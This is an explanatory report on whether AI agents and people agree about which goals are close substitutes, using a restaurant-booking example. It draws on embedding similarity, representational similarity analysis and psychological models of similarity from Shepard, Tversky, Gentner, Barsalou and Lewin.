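# Whether AI systems and people agree on which goals are close substitutes

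## What it means for one goal to be a close substitute for another

Goal substitution is the pursuit of a different goal from the one someone asked for, usually because the original cannot be achieved. People constantly do this for each other, as when a friend sent out for basil comes back with oregano, or a secretary who cannot get seats on the morning train books the next one. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, now do it too when they make bookings, buy things and write code. An agent given an impossible instruction can stop, ask, or pursue a similar goal. However, a person may not accept one goal in place of another just because an AI system treats them as similar.

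In this report, a *goal* is a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about, such as a table booked for Friday at seven. The *intent* is the purpose behind the stated goal. A *substitute* is a goal that the person would accept instead of the one they stated, given that intent. A substitution is *proposed* if the assistant asks the person before making it, and *silent* otherwise.

### A table for four on Friday at seven

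Suppose someone asks an assistant, human or software, to book a table for four at Trattoria Lucia, an Italian restaurant, on Friday at seven. Lucia is full, in the sense that no table for four remains at that hour. Four alternatives do remain:

- a table for four at Lucia at nine
- a table for four at another Italian restaurant at seven
- takeaway from Lucia
- a table for two at Lucia at seven

If the dinner is a birthday at someone's favourite restaurant, nine o'clock will probably do, but another restaurant won't. If the aim is to feed two small children before bedtime, nine o'clock is too late, the other restaurant is fine, and takeaway may even be better than the original plan. The table for two seems useless in both cases, but it would suit a couple who had asked for four seats only in case some friends could come. The wording of the request is the same in all three cases, so nobody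 could rank the alternatives correctly from the words alone.

### Description, purpose and trade

"Close" can mean three things. *Similarity of description* is overlap in the stated details. By that standard, the table for two is an excellent substitute, since it differs from the request by one word, and takeaway is a poor one. *Similarity of purpose* is how well an alternative would do the job of the original. It can't be judged until someone specifies the intent. *Willingness to trade* is what a person would give up to have one thing rather than another.

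Research on language has a compact way of writing down the gap between description and purpose. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, argue that "how similar are these two sentences?" may be an ill-defined question as long as nobody names the aspect that counts. They write the overall similarity of two sentences as a weighted sum:

$$\text{sim}(s_1,s_2)=\sum_i w_i\,\text{sim}_{c_i}(s_1,s_2),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

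Each $c_i$ is one aspect, $\text{sim}_{c_i}$ is the similarity in that respect, and $w_i$ is the weight a particular judge gives that aspect, usually without stating it. One example pair describes a windsurfer and a surfer. Human judges rated the similarity 5 out of 5 for "the base of the object" (both stand on a board) and 1 for "the way the object is propelled".

For the restaurant, the aspects are the place, the hour, the cuisine and the number of seats. Their weights depend on the person's intent, so the place matters most for a birthday and the hour matters most when the children are hungry. The formula fits goals imperfectly, though, because in a sum a good match on three aspects can make up for a failure on the fourth. Some parts of a goal are conditions, and an alternative that fails one is not a substitute, however well it matches otherwise. For example, a table with two seats too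 few won't do, even if the cuisine and the hour are right.

The idea of willingness to trade comes from economics, where two goods are substitutes if a rise in the price of one raises demand for the other. The *marginal rate of substitution* measures how much of one good a person could give up for a little more of another and be equally well off. A birthday guest who is indifferent between Lucia at half past eight and the other restaurant at seven would wait up to ninety minutes longer to eat at Lucia. The rate changes as dinner gets later. Most people would hardly mind moving dinner from seven to half past, but moving it from nine to half past nine may ruin their evening.

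A substitute has to serve the person's purpose, and the person has to be willing to make the switch. An option can meet one condition without the other. A restaurant across the city might serve the birthday perfectly well, but nobody wants the drive. If Lucia offered a free dinner next month to anyone who gave up Friday, the guest might accept, but the birthday would go uncelebrated. Two goals can also be related without being substitutes. A taxi to Lucia goes with a table at Lucia (economists call such pairs complements), but no one accepts the ride in place of the meal. Similar descriptions are at best a clue that one goal can substitute for another.

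### Embeddings and cosine similarity

It is a clue that machines rely on heavily, because text is what they have. An *embedding* is the list of numbers by which a model represents an item, and one can treat the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Models built to produce embeddings learn from examples to put texts with similar meanings near each other and dissimilar ones far apart. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $x$ and $y$:

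$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. One minus this value is the cosine distance.

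Hours and party sizes are numbers, which embeddings represent poorly. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on short phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters", and on similar phrases for seconds, kilograms and liters. Two of the most downloaded models placed 2.5 of a unit closer to 7.5 than to 3, probably because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike on the page. When given one quantity and two others to compare with it, the 24 models correctly identified the nearer one 68% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Embedding models do no better with numbers in longer texts. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports that 13 models averaged 54% accuracy on a retrieval task that depended on numerical details, where chance was again 50%.

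Cosine similarity can also miss small words that change a sentence's meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a pair of long, nearly identical sentences with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the figure to 0.98. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed mathematically that for some simple linear models cosine similarity can be arbitrary because it depends on settings the designer chose for other reasons.

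None of these tests used goals. But the models made errors on details like "seven" versus "nine" and "four" versus "two", so a system that ranked the restaurant alternatives by cosine similarity alone could easily rank the useless table for two first. The results concern embeddings, and a language model that reasons through the request in words may do much better.

A plain embedding also can't represent the intent, since it gives each text only one point. Deshpande and colleagues tested what happens when the aspect being compared varies, using 18,908 examples in which people had scored the similarity of two sentences under a stated condition. SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, had reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with human scores on the ordinary task but reached only 0.48 on the conditional one. GPT-4, the leading chat model of 2023, reached 0.44 on the conditional task. *CASE* (2025)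 tries to fix this by having a language model encode the condition in light of each sentence, so that the distance between the same two sentences can change with the condition. For goals, the condition would be the intent, which someone would still have to know.

### Which one does not belong?

Researchers can't directly observe an embedding in a person's mind, so they collect judgments. People use rating scales differently, which *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives as a reason for showing items in threes. In an *odd-one-out judgment*, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which also marks those two as the closest pair. For example, a person might see the original request and two alternatives, Lucia at nine and the other restaurant at seven. If they pick the other restaurant, they have judged Lucia at nine and the original request to be the closest pair.

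A model can take the same test. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) gets the model's answer from its embeddings by computing the dot product for each of the three possible pairs and taking the pair with the largest value as the closest. In an anchored version of the test, one item is fixed and the task is to choose which of the other two is more like it. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) treats the two versions as equivalent framings. The anchored version is more natural for substitutes, because the request is the anchor and the alternatives are its possible replacements.

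Thousands of these choices can be combined into a map of how similar the items are. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* covers 1,854 everyday objects and defines the similarity of two of them as the probability that people leave that pair together, averaged over every possible third object. Alternatively, an algorithm can place the items as points and move them until the pairs that people matched most often are closest together. Studdiford and colleagues did this for 77 language models, asking each one 35,000 anchored questions about 128 objects, a sample from the 341,376 possible triplets. Five restaurant bookings make only ten triplets, so collecting the choices would take little work. The averaging is harder to apply to goals. An average over thousands of contexts suits a question like "how alike are a lion and a banjo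 in general?", but a person who needs to replace a fully booked restaurant for a birthday on Friday is choosing in one context.

### Comparing two systems

A system's *similarity structure* is the pattern of which items are near to which others. *Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems have the same similarity structure. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea through psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, where it has had half a dozen names. Alignment between a person and a model is hard to measure because they have no coordinates in common. The model may use 4,096 numbers per item, while the person has supplied only choices.

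*Representational similarity analysis* gets round this by comparing distances instead of coordinates. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the procedure for brain recordings, but it works for anything that yields distances:

1. For each system, compute the distance between every pair of items and enter it in a square table. The diagonal is zero, since every item is at no distance from itself.
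2. Take each pair once. With $n$ items there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.
3. Within each system, rank the pairs from nearest to farthest.
4. Correlate the two sets of ranks.

The usual correlation is Spearman's. With $m$ pairs and no ties, and with $d$ as the difference between a pair's two ranks, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that both systems rank the distances in the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing ranks because there is seldom reason to assume that distances in one system are proportional to distances in the other. The method is still routinely used. For example, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) applies it, with cosine distances and Spearman's correlation, to compare model embeddings with brain responses and with people's similarity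 judgments.

One feature of the table matters for goals. It normally holds a single distance for each pair, the same in both directions, and substitution can run one way only: someone who asked for nine o'clock might happily take seven, while the family with small children cannot take nine for seven. (Psychologists disagree about whether human similarity is symmetric at all.)

*Procrustes comparison* rotates one set of points, and usually shifts and rescales it too, until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points in the other set. The remaining distance measures the disagreement.

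### High agreement, wrong booking

How well two systems agree on the order of all alternatives from nearest to farthest is their *overall rank agreement*. Whether they pick the same single nearest alternative is their *top-choice agreement*. It is easy to have a great deal of the one and none of the other. Take the birthday dinner, with invented distances for a person and a machine:

| Pair | Person (invented) | Rank | Machine (invented) | Rank |
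|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request – Lucia at nine | 0.10 | 1 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Request – other restaurant | 0.20 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Lucia at nine – other restaurant | 0.30 | 3 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Lucia at nine – takeaway | 0.45 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Request – takeaway | 0.50 | 5 | 0.22 | 5 |
| Other restaurant – takeaway | 0.55 | 6 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Request – table for two | 0.60 | 7 | 0.28 | 7 |
| Lucia at nine – table for two | 0.65 | 8 | 0.30 | 8 |
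| Other restaurant – table for two | 0.70 | 9 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Takeaway – table for two | 0.80 | 10 | 0.40 | 10 |

The machine's distances are all smaller, which makes no difference once they become ranks. Only the top two pairs have changed places, so $\sum d^2 = 1+1 = 2$ and

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{10\times 99}\approx 0.99$$

This is almost perfect agreement by the standards of representational similarity analysis, but the machine books the wrong restaurant. The overall rank agreement across only the four pairs that include the request is still high, at $1-12/60=0.8$, and the booking is still wrong. Agreement can also be low when the booking is right. If the person ranks the options nine o'clock, other restaurant, takeaway, table for two, and a machine ranks them nine o'clock, table for two, takeaway, other restaurant, the rank agreement is only 0.2, but the machine makes the right booking.

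Larger sets make the problem worse. Swapping the first two of a hundred alternatives lowers $\rho$ by about 0.00001. The formula gives that swap the same weight as one between the ninety-eighth and ninety-ninth places, where the order hardly matters.

A middle course is to compare short lists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses a measure that lists each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in both systems and calculates the share the two lists have in common. In the invented example, with the request as the item, the lists agree fully at $k=2$ and not at all at $k=1$. An assistant would have served this person by proposing its best two options, but not by silently booking its favourite. The agreement expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, where $n$ counts the request and its alternatives, so with four alternatives a random pick matches the person's top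 choice a quarter of the time.

Real systems show the same split between whole maps and neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images. Earlier work had suggested that more capable models come to share one overall geometry, but much of that trend was an artefact, because wider and deeper models score higher on the usual measures even when nothing connects them. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data gave. For a standard whole-map measure, the correlation between alignment and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, without agreeing on how far apart they are. This may be encouraging for substitution, which depends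 on neighbours, but the study tested agreement between models about pictures, using lists of ten neighbours, and not agreement between models and people about goals.

Gröger and colleagues also point out that if the full geometry matches, the neighbourhoods must match too, but the reverse need not be true. That guarantee requires an exact match and can fail at 0.99, as the birthday example shows. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes a real case of near-identical maps with different local detail. Two ways of adjusting image models towards human judgments produced similarity tables with the same overall pattern, though only one was designed to preserve the models' original neighbourhoods.

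### The human ceiling

Even a perfect method would not bring a model to full agreement with people, because people do not fully agree with each other. Their level of agreement is called the *human ceiling*, or noise ceiling. Nili and colleagues estimate it between two bounds. They get the upper bound by correlating each person's table with the average of everyone's tables, which inflates the correlation because the average includes that person's own table. They get the lower bound by correlating each person's table with the average of all the others. A model that falls below this range has room to improve. If a model reaches the range and the range is still far below 1, we can learn more only from better data.

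The ceiling on a model's score can be surprisingly low. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports a ceiling of 66.67% for odd-one-out judgments on everyday objects, where guessing gives 33%. On the paper's new set of images, the ceiling ranged from 61.92%, when the three pictures came from broadly different categories, to 89.21%, when the task was to spot the boundary of a category. A score of 62% would therefore be about as good as possible on the first task but mediocre on the second.

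Some of their models scored above the human ceiling of 61.92%, at 65.70% to 68.56%. This is possible because the models were scored on how often they matched the majority answer, which varies less than individual answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of people would take Lucia at nine and 40% the other restaurant. Two people drawn at random agree 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). A machine that always answers "nine" matches 60% of individuals, and matches the majority every time.

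A system that follows the majority also chooses the wrong dinner for four people in ten. With pictures of objects, it is reasonable to treat most disagreement as noise around a common answer. But with goals, the 40% may be parents of small children, who would give the same answer if asked again. If the question states the intent, the two groups should separate, and each should have a higher ceiling.

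## How people judge similarity

Birthday guests and parents of small children judge the same restaurant bookings by different standards, and psychologists have spent decades modeling such judgments. Some models treat an item as a point in a space, others as a set of features or a structure of related parts, and the models can differ on which alternative is closest to a request. Nearly all the evidence is about things like countries, letters, faces and vehicles. A later study of sixty everyday actions is closer to goals, but applying the models to a restaurant booking is still an extrapolation.

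### Distance in a mental space

In the oldest of these models, similar items lie close together in a mental space. The space looks much like a set of embeddings, except that researchers calculate the positions from people's judgments, or from how often people mistake one item for another. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law about such spaces. When someone learns something about one item, the chance that they will extend it to another item falls roughly exponentially with the distance $d$ between the two:

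$$g(d)=e^{-kd}$$

The constant $k$ sets how steep the fall is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant's confidence in a later table is 1 at seven and halves with each hour after that, to 1/2 at eight, 1/4 at nine and 1/8 at ten.

Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain why the curve should have this shape. An animal that finds an unfamiliar plant edible can expect other plants of the same kind to be edible too, but it doesn't know which plants those are. Shepard called this unknown set of items that share a consequence a *consequential region*. In the restaurant case, the region is the range of hours that would suit the diner, and the assistant knows only that seven falls inside it.

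Along a single dimension the calculation is short. A range of length $s$ can slide through a distance $s$ and still cover seven o'clock, but only through $s-d$ if it must also cover a time $d$ hours away. If $p(s)$ is the probability of each length before the request arrives, the chance that the range covers both times, given that it covers seven, is

$$g(d)=\frac{\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,p(s)\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s\,p(s)\,ds}$$

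An assistant that knows only the length's rough average should use $p(s)=ke^{-ks}$, the distribution that adds the least information beyond that average. The integrals then give exactly $e^{-kd}$. According to Shepard and Kannappan, other reasonable choices of $p(s)$ give nearly the same curve.

The law describes how someone guesses without knowing the true boundaries, so the diner's own tolerance can have a different shape. Most people hardly mind waiting from seven until half past, yet the exponential curve falls fastest there. The theory allows for this, because the curve should move towards the true boundaries as evidence comes in. Shepard and Kannappan simulated the process with a small neural network whose 20 inputs stood for steps along one dimension, such as musical pitch. After they trained it on step 10, its response fell exponentially on either side. Training on step 12 added a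 second peak, and showing it that step 9 had no reward produced a sharp drop there. Similarly, an assistant that hears "half past seven is fine, eight is too late" has learned that a boundary lies between those times, and should treat eight o'clock as unacceptable rather than slightly worse than half past seven.

The network also learned more slowly when the rewarded steps were scattered among unrewarded ones. Acceptable substitutes for a dinner may well be scattered in the same way. The family with small children can use takeaway but not a table at Lucia at nine, even though the table has more in common with the original request.

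### Shared and distinctive features

Under the mathematical definition of distance, every item is at zero distance from itself, the distance from $a$ to $b$ equals the distance from $b$ to $a$, and a direct route is never longer than a detour through a third item. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that people's judgments of similarity obey any of these rules. He challenged the third with an example from the Cold War, in which Jamaica resembled Cuba because the two were neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

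Tversky's alternative, the *contrast model*, treats each item as a set of features. Similarity rises with the features that two items share and falls with those that only one of them has:

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the feature sets of items $a$ and $b$. $A\cap B$ contains the shared features, $A-B$ the features that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ the features that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nonnegative weights.

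This scheme can treat quantities as nested sets, so a table for four has all the features of a table for two, plus two more seats. Suppose both tables are at Lucia on Friday at seven, with invented values of 4 for the restaurant, 2 for the day and hour together, and 2 for each seat. The tables share features worth $4+2+4=10$. The larger one has extra features worth 4, and the smaller one has none. With $\theta=1$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, the similarity is $10-0.5\times4=8$ in both directions.

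However, "how similar is $a$ to $b$?" has a direction. Tversky argued that people who hear it concentrate on $a$, the subject of the comparison, so that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$ the results differ:

$$S(\text{two},\text{four})=10-0.8\times0-0.2\times4=9.2$$

$$S(\text{four},\text{two})=10-0.8\times4-0.2\times0=6.8$$

The table for two is more similar to the table for four than the table for four is to the table for two. The similarity of $A$ to $B$ minus the similarity of $B$ to $A$ is $(\alpha-\beta)\,[f(B-A)-f(A-B)]$, which is zero if the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal or if the two items' distinctive features are equally prominent.

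Tversky tested this by giving two groups of 77 students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders. On average, the students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the reverse. The asymmetry was much stronger when another group chose between wordings, with 66 of 69 students preferring "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. It also appeared in errors when people compared briefly flashed letters with a standard. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was the simpler letter. However, later experimenters found the asymmetry in ratings only under fairly narrow conditions, and Tversky thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many settings.

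For bookings, this asymmetry is backwards. A party of two can sit at a table for four, but a party of four can't use a table for two. The person cares about which requested features the alternative lacks, so those features should get the heavier weight. If we give them the 0.8 weight, the table for two scores 6.8 as a replacement for the table for four, and the table for four scores 9.2 as a replacement for the table for two. This is an inference from the model, since Tversky's participants never had to replace anything. But it suggests that an assistant trained on answers to "how similar is this to what you asked for?" could learn the wrong weights for substitution.

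Tversky also found that people attend more to shared features when they judge similarity and more to distinctive features when they judge difference. Of the students asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% picked West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Of those asked which pair was more different, 70% also picked the two Germanys, because they knew more about both what the two shared and how they differed. Picking the odd one out of three may therefore not always be equivalent to picking the closest pair.

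The contrast model can predict similarity quite well once people have supplied the features. Tversky asked 40 students to list the features of 12 vehicles and another 48 to rate how similar the vehicles were. Counts of shared and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72, and at 0.87 when he took into account how often people had mentioned each feature. Researchers could do the same with bookings, but the method would miss hard conditions, as Deshpande and colleagues' weighted sum does.

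### When an extra option changes the answer

Tversky also claimed that how much a feature counts depends on the other items on the list. If every restaurant with a free table is Italian, cuisine doesn't divide the options and should carry little weight. Adding a sushi bar makes cuisine matter, so the Italian restaurants should seem more alike than before. Tversky called a feature's usefulness for dividing the options its *diagnosticity*.

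His best-known demonstration asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Sweden and Hungary were always on the list, and the third country varied:

| Third country | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, in *Respects for Similarity*, attribute the reversal to how people group the countries. When the choices include Poland and Hungary, both then communist, people group by politics and match Austria with Sweden. They group by geography when the choices include Norway and Sweden, which puts Austria with Hungary.

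A simpler explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden. If everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary, the comparison is between 49% for Sweden in the first group and 40% for Sweden and Norway together in the second, a fall of 9 points instead of 35.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations. They call vote-splitting a "substitution effect", a term from economics unrelated to goal substitution. People in their studies first chose the most similar item and then ranked all three. Vote-splitting changes how many people put Sweden first, but it gives nobody a reason to move Sweden below Hungary, so a change in the order of those two would be evidence for Tversky's account.

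Evers and Lakens ran four studies, using faces and countries with both Dutch students and American online workers. First choices shifted as Tversky had found, but less strongly, with an overall effect of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43). In the rankings the effect was 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25), statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the study of faces with American workers showed a shift of 17.5 percentage points in the rankings. They could not say whether this was a false positive or a sign that diagnosticity works only for features people can see directly. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that diagnosticity affects judgments about bookings.

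Vote-splitting matters when comparing a machine's top choice with people's. If half of a group cares most about eating at a restaurant called Lucia and half about eating at seven, they divide evenly between Lucia at nine and another restaurant at seven. When a table at Lucia at a quarter past nine is added, the Lucia half may split. If it splits evenly, the other restaurant gets twice the votes of either table at Lucia. Nobody's preferences have changed, but a machine that always picks Lucia at nine no longer matches the most common answer. Asking people to rank the options avoids this problem.

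### Matching relations

A list of features doesn't show how the features fit together. "A table for four at seven" and "a table for seven at four" contain the same two numbers, so someone comparing only lists of the numbers would count two matches. To compare the bookings properly, one has to match party size with party size and hour with hour.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's *structure-mapping* theory, which she developed to explain analogies, starts from this matching. It distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing ("X is large"), from relations, which connect two or more ("X revolves around Y"). An atom is like the solar system because electrons revolve around a nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, and it doesn't matter that the sun is hot and yellow. Medin and colleagues argue that ordinary similarity judgments involve much the same process as analogies. A computer program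 called the structure-mapping engine carries it out roughly as follows:

1. It finds every local match between the two descriptions, even if some matches conflict.
2. It combines the matches into consistent sets, in which each element has only one partner and matched relations connect matched elements.
3. It favours sets in which the relations form a connected system, especially where one relation explains another.
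4. It takes anything that belongs to the shared system but is missing from one side, and proposes it as an inference about that side.

Of all the models, this one deals most directly with goals that involve different objects but serve the same purpose. In the birthday dinner, friends gather around a guest somewhere she loves, and this makes her feel celebrated. Tickets for all four to her favourite play involve no food or table, but they preserve all of those relations. The last step adds the practical inference that if the friends had to keep Friday evening free for the dinner, they will have to keep an evening free for the play. A table for two at Lucia, by contrast, keeps the place and the food but breaks up the gathering.

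The request contains none of these relations, however. Someone has to know why the dinner matters before they can begin the mapping, and adults often supply such knowledge without noticing. Medin and colleagues cite Gentner's finding that a typical five-year-old explains "a cloud is like a sponge" by saying that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back later. Similarly, beginners in physics sort problems by surface details, while experts sort them by the underlying principle. An assistant that knows nothing about the diner is like the beginner, because it has only the place, hour and party size to compare.

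### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the notion of similarity was empty. In a 1972 attack that Medin and colleagues quote, he called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Any two things share endlessly many properties. A restaurant table and a lighthouse both weigh less than the moon, less than the moon plus a gram, and so on. Counting shared properties therefore can't show how similar two things are until someone decides which properties count. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, we hardly know what she means until she adds that both are avid chess players. By then she no longer needs the word "similar". Goodman would presumably have told the assistant that "the most similar free table" is incomplete until someone says which properties matter. He wanted people to state the kind of weights that Deshpande and colleagues' sum leaves unstated.

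*On the similarity of features* takes the objection further. It argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so no one can fix the list of features in advance and without a context. Medin and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Benny Shanon, in which several aunts inspect a newborn nephew and each sees the features of a different ancestor, because the features she finds depend on the face she compares him with.

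Medin and colleagues accept much of this, and describe their own experiments as showing that similarity is "even disturbingly flexible". But they reply that it varies in orderly ways, which psychologists can discover. For example, people rate a snake and a raccoon as much more alike if someone mentions pets first. Three-year-olds asked "Can you find another wug?" look for an object of the same shape, and do so less when asked just to "find another one".

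The comparison itself also helps determine which features people consider. Someone comparing England with the United States might think of English football and then check whether Americans play it too, though the sport might not have come to mind otherwise. In the restaurant example, comparing the original booking with takeaway makes people think about where to eat, and comparing it with Lucia at nine makes them think about bedtime.

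Goodman also overlooks how people combine several respects into one judgment. Medin and colleagues report evidence from research on categories that people multiply matches instead of adding them. This agrees with Shepard's law, because if distances along separate dimensions add up, then $e^{-k(d_1+d_2)}=e^{-kd_1}\times e^{-kd_2}$. Adding and multiplying can rate the same substitute very differently. Suppose an alternative matches the request perfectly on place, hour and cuisine, each scored 1, but scores only 0.05 on seats. The average of the four scores is 0.76, which suggests a good substitute, but their product is only 0.05. With multiplication, one very low score is enough to rule out an option, which is how a hard condition should work.

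These replies seem enough to justify studying similarity in psychology. They are less useful to an AI assistant, because knowing that similarity judgments change with context in an orderly way helps only if the assistant knows which context the person is in.

### Categories built around a goal

The members of some categories have almost nothing in common except a purpose. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, gave the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, including children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. A dog is far more like other mammals than like a stereo, yet most mammals don't belong on the list. People create such categories when they need them, and Barsalou wanted to know whether all the members are equally good examples or whether some are better than others, as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

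Two of Barsalou's categories were "ways to make friends" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". The members of each are alternative means to one end, so they are much like substitute goals. In the Mafia story, Roy has double-crossed the mob in Las Vegas, and his options include taking a new identity in the mountains of South America, moving to Reno, and staying put. Twelve undergraduates circled the options that belonged to each category and ranked all six from best to worst. Agreement on the rankings averaged 0.87, where 1 is complete agreement. It fell to 0.54 among the options that clearly belonged, so much of the overall agreement came from telling good options from hopeless ones.

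A second experiment compared nine goal-based categories with nine ordinary ones, such as fruit and furniture. Typicality ratings from two different people had an average correlation of 0.56 for the goal-based categories and 0.50 for the ordinary ones, a difference that was not significant. People agreed much less about which members came to mind. When 20 students named the first four members they could think of, they produced 37 different answers per goal-based category, compared with about 20 per ordinary one. These results give a rough idea of how much agreement about goals to expect between an AI system and a person. People agree moderately well on how good the options they are given are, and an assistant can help by suggesting options they would not have thought of.

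The best examples of an ordinary category tend to be the members most like the others. In the encyclopedia entry *Ad Hoc Categories*, which reviews four decades of research, Barsalou (2026) reports that this resemblance doesn't predict the best examples of goal-based categories. Those are the members closest to an *ideal*, the feature that would serve the goal perfectly. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, even though hardly any food has none. Ideals also matter in ordinary categories, and people judge how good an example a vegetable is partly by how nutritious it is.

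Barsalou also describes how people build these categories by adding constraints and things to optimise. A person in Glasgow planning a holiday might require a place they can reach by train and prefer one with as few stops as possible. Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris all meet the requirement, and the preference helps the person choose among them. The family with small children might need food for four before half past seven, and their ideal might be to eat at once with no fuss. Takeaway shares few features with the original booking, but it comes closer to that ideal.

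### What a fixed distance leaves out

Models of how people judge similarity make different predictions about substitutes. An assistant that gives each option one embedding, computes one distance for each pair, and offers the option nearest to the request could reproduce only some of those predictions.

| Model | Prediction about substitute goals | Can a fixed, symmetric distance reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
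| Mental space | Confidence in an alternative falls off exponentially, then changes shape as the person reveals limits | The initial fall, yes; limits only if they lie equally far in every direction |
| Contrast model, with most weight on what the request would lose | A larger table replaces a smaller one more readily than the reverse | No |
| Structure-mapping | A goal with different objects can be the nearest, if it preserves the right relations | For one purpose at a time |
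| Goal-derived categories | The best alternative is nearest the ideal, and may be better than the original | No |

Asymmetry is the easiest of the failures to repair. If we treat the weighted features of the two tables as coordinates, so that the dot product equals the value of the shared features, the cosine similarity is $10/\sqrt{14\times10}\approx0.85$, whichever table the person asked for. Dividing the dot product by the value of the request's features alone gives the share of the request that the alternative covers. This is $10/14\approx0.71$ when a party of four is offered the table for two, and $10/10=1$ when a couple is offered the table for four. Tversky lists this measure as a special case of a model related to the contrast model. The coordinates of a real embedding don't correspond as neatly to features, so the repair may work less well there.

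Jamaica, Cuba and Russia pose a less obvious problem for embeddings. Cosine distance can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but angles can't. If two options each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a third, their similarity with each other must therefore be at least 0.62. Lucia at nine is close to the original request because of the place, and close to another restaurant at nine because of the hour. If both pairs are close in a single embedding space, the other restaurant must also be fairly close to the request, although it matches neither the place nor the hour.

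The birthday guests and the parents also need different distances between the same bookings, so the assistant would have to recalculate the distances for each intent, as *CASE* does for sentences. The evidence that distances should change with intent is much stronger than the evidence that they should change with the list of options, an effect that largely disappeared in Evers and Lakens' rankings.

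Lastly, an assistant that measures distance from the request can never find a better option, because nothing is closer to the request than the request itself. Yet takeaway was better for the hungry family than what they requested. The assistant could measure distance from the ideal instead, if it knew the ideal, but people don't always accept what would serve them best. Experiments on foods and tasks have tested which substitutes people accept.

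## Which substitutes people accept, and which satisfy them

A person can accept a substitute and still want the original. The psychologist Kurt Lewin distinguished an activity's *valence*, which is how strongly it attracts someone, from its *satisfaction value*, which is how far doing it removes the need behind it. His *Field Theory in Social Science* describes students who failed to throw rings over a bottle and started throwing them over nearby hooks instead. The hooks appealed to them, but hitting the hooks seemed only to agitate them further. An assistant that measured success by how often people accepted its suggestions would count the hooks as a successful substitute.

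### Interrupted tasks

From the late 1920s, Lewin's students measured satisfaction value by watching what people did afterwards. An experimenter gave someone a task, interrupted it partway through, and then left the person free to go back to it. In Ovsiankina's experiments about 80% of people did. Later experimenters put a second task between the interruption and the free period. If fewer people then returned to the first task, the second had presumably met part of the same need. Lissner expressed this *substitute value* as a ratio:

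$$V=\frac{\text{share who go back when there is no substitute task}}{\text{share who go back after the substitute task}}$$

A value of 1 means the second task did not substitute for the first, and a value of 2 means it halved the number of people who went back to the first.

The method works only if people dependably want to finish what they started, and it seems that they do. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025), a meta-analysis, found a general tendency to resume interrupted tasks. It found no support for a more famous claim from Lewin's group, that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones.

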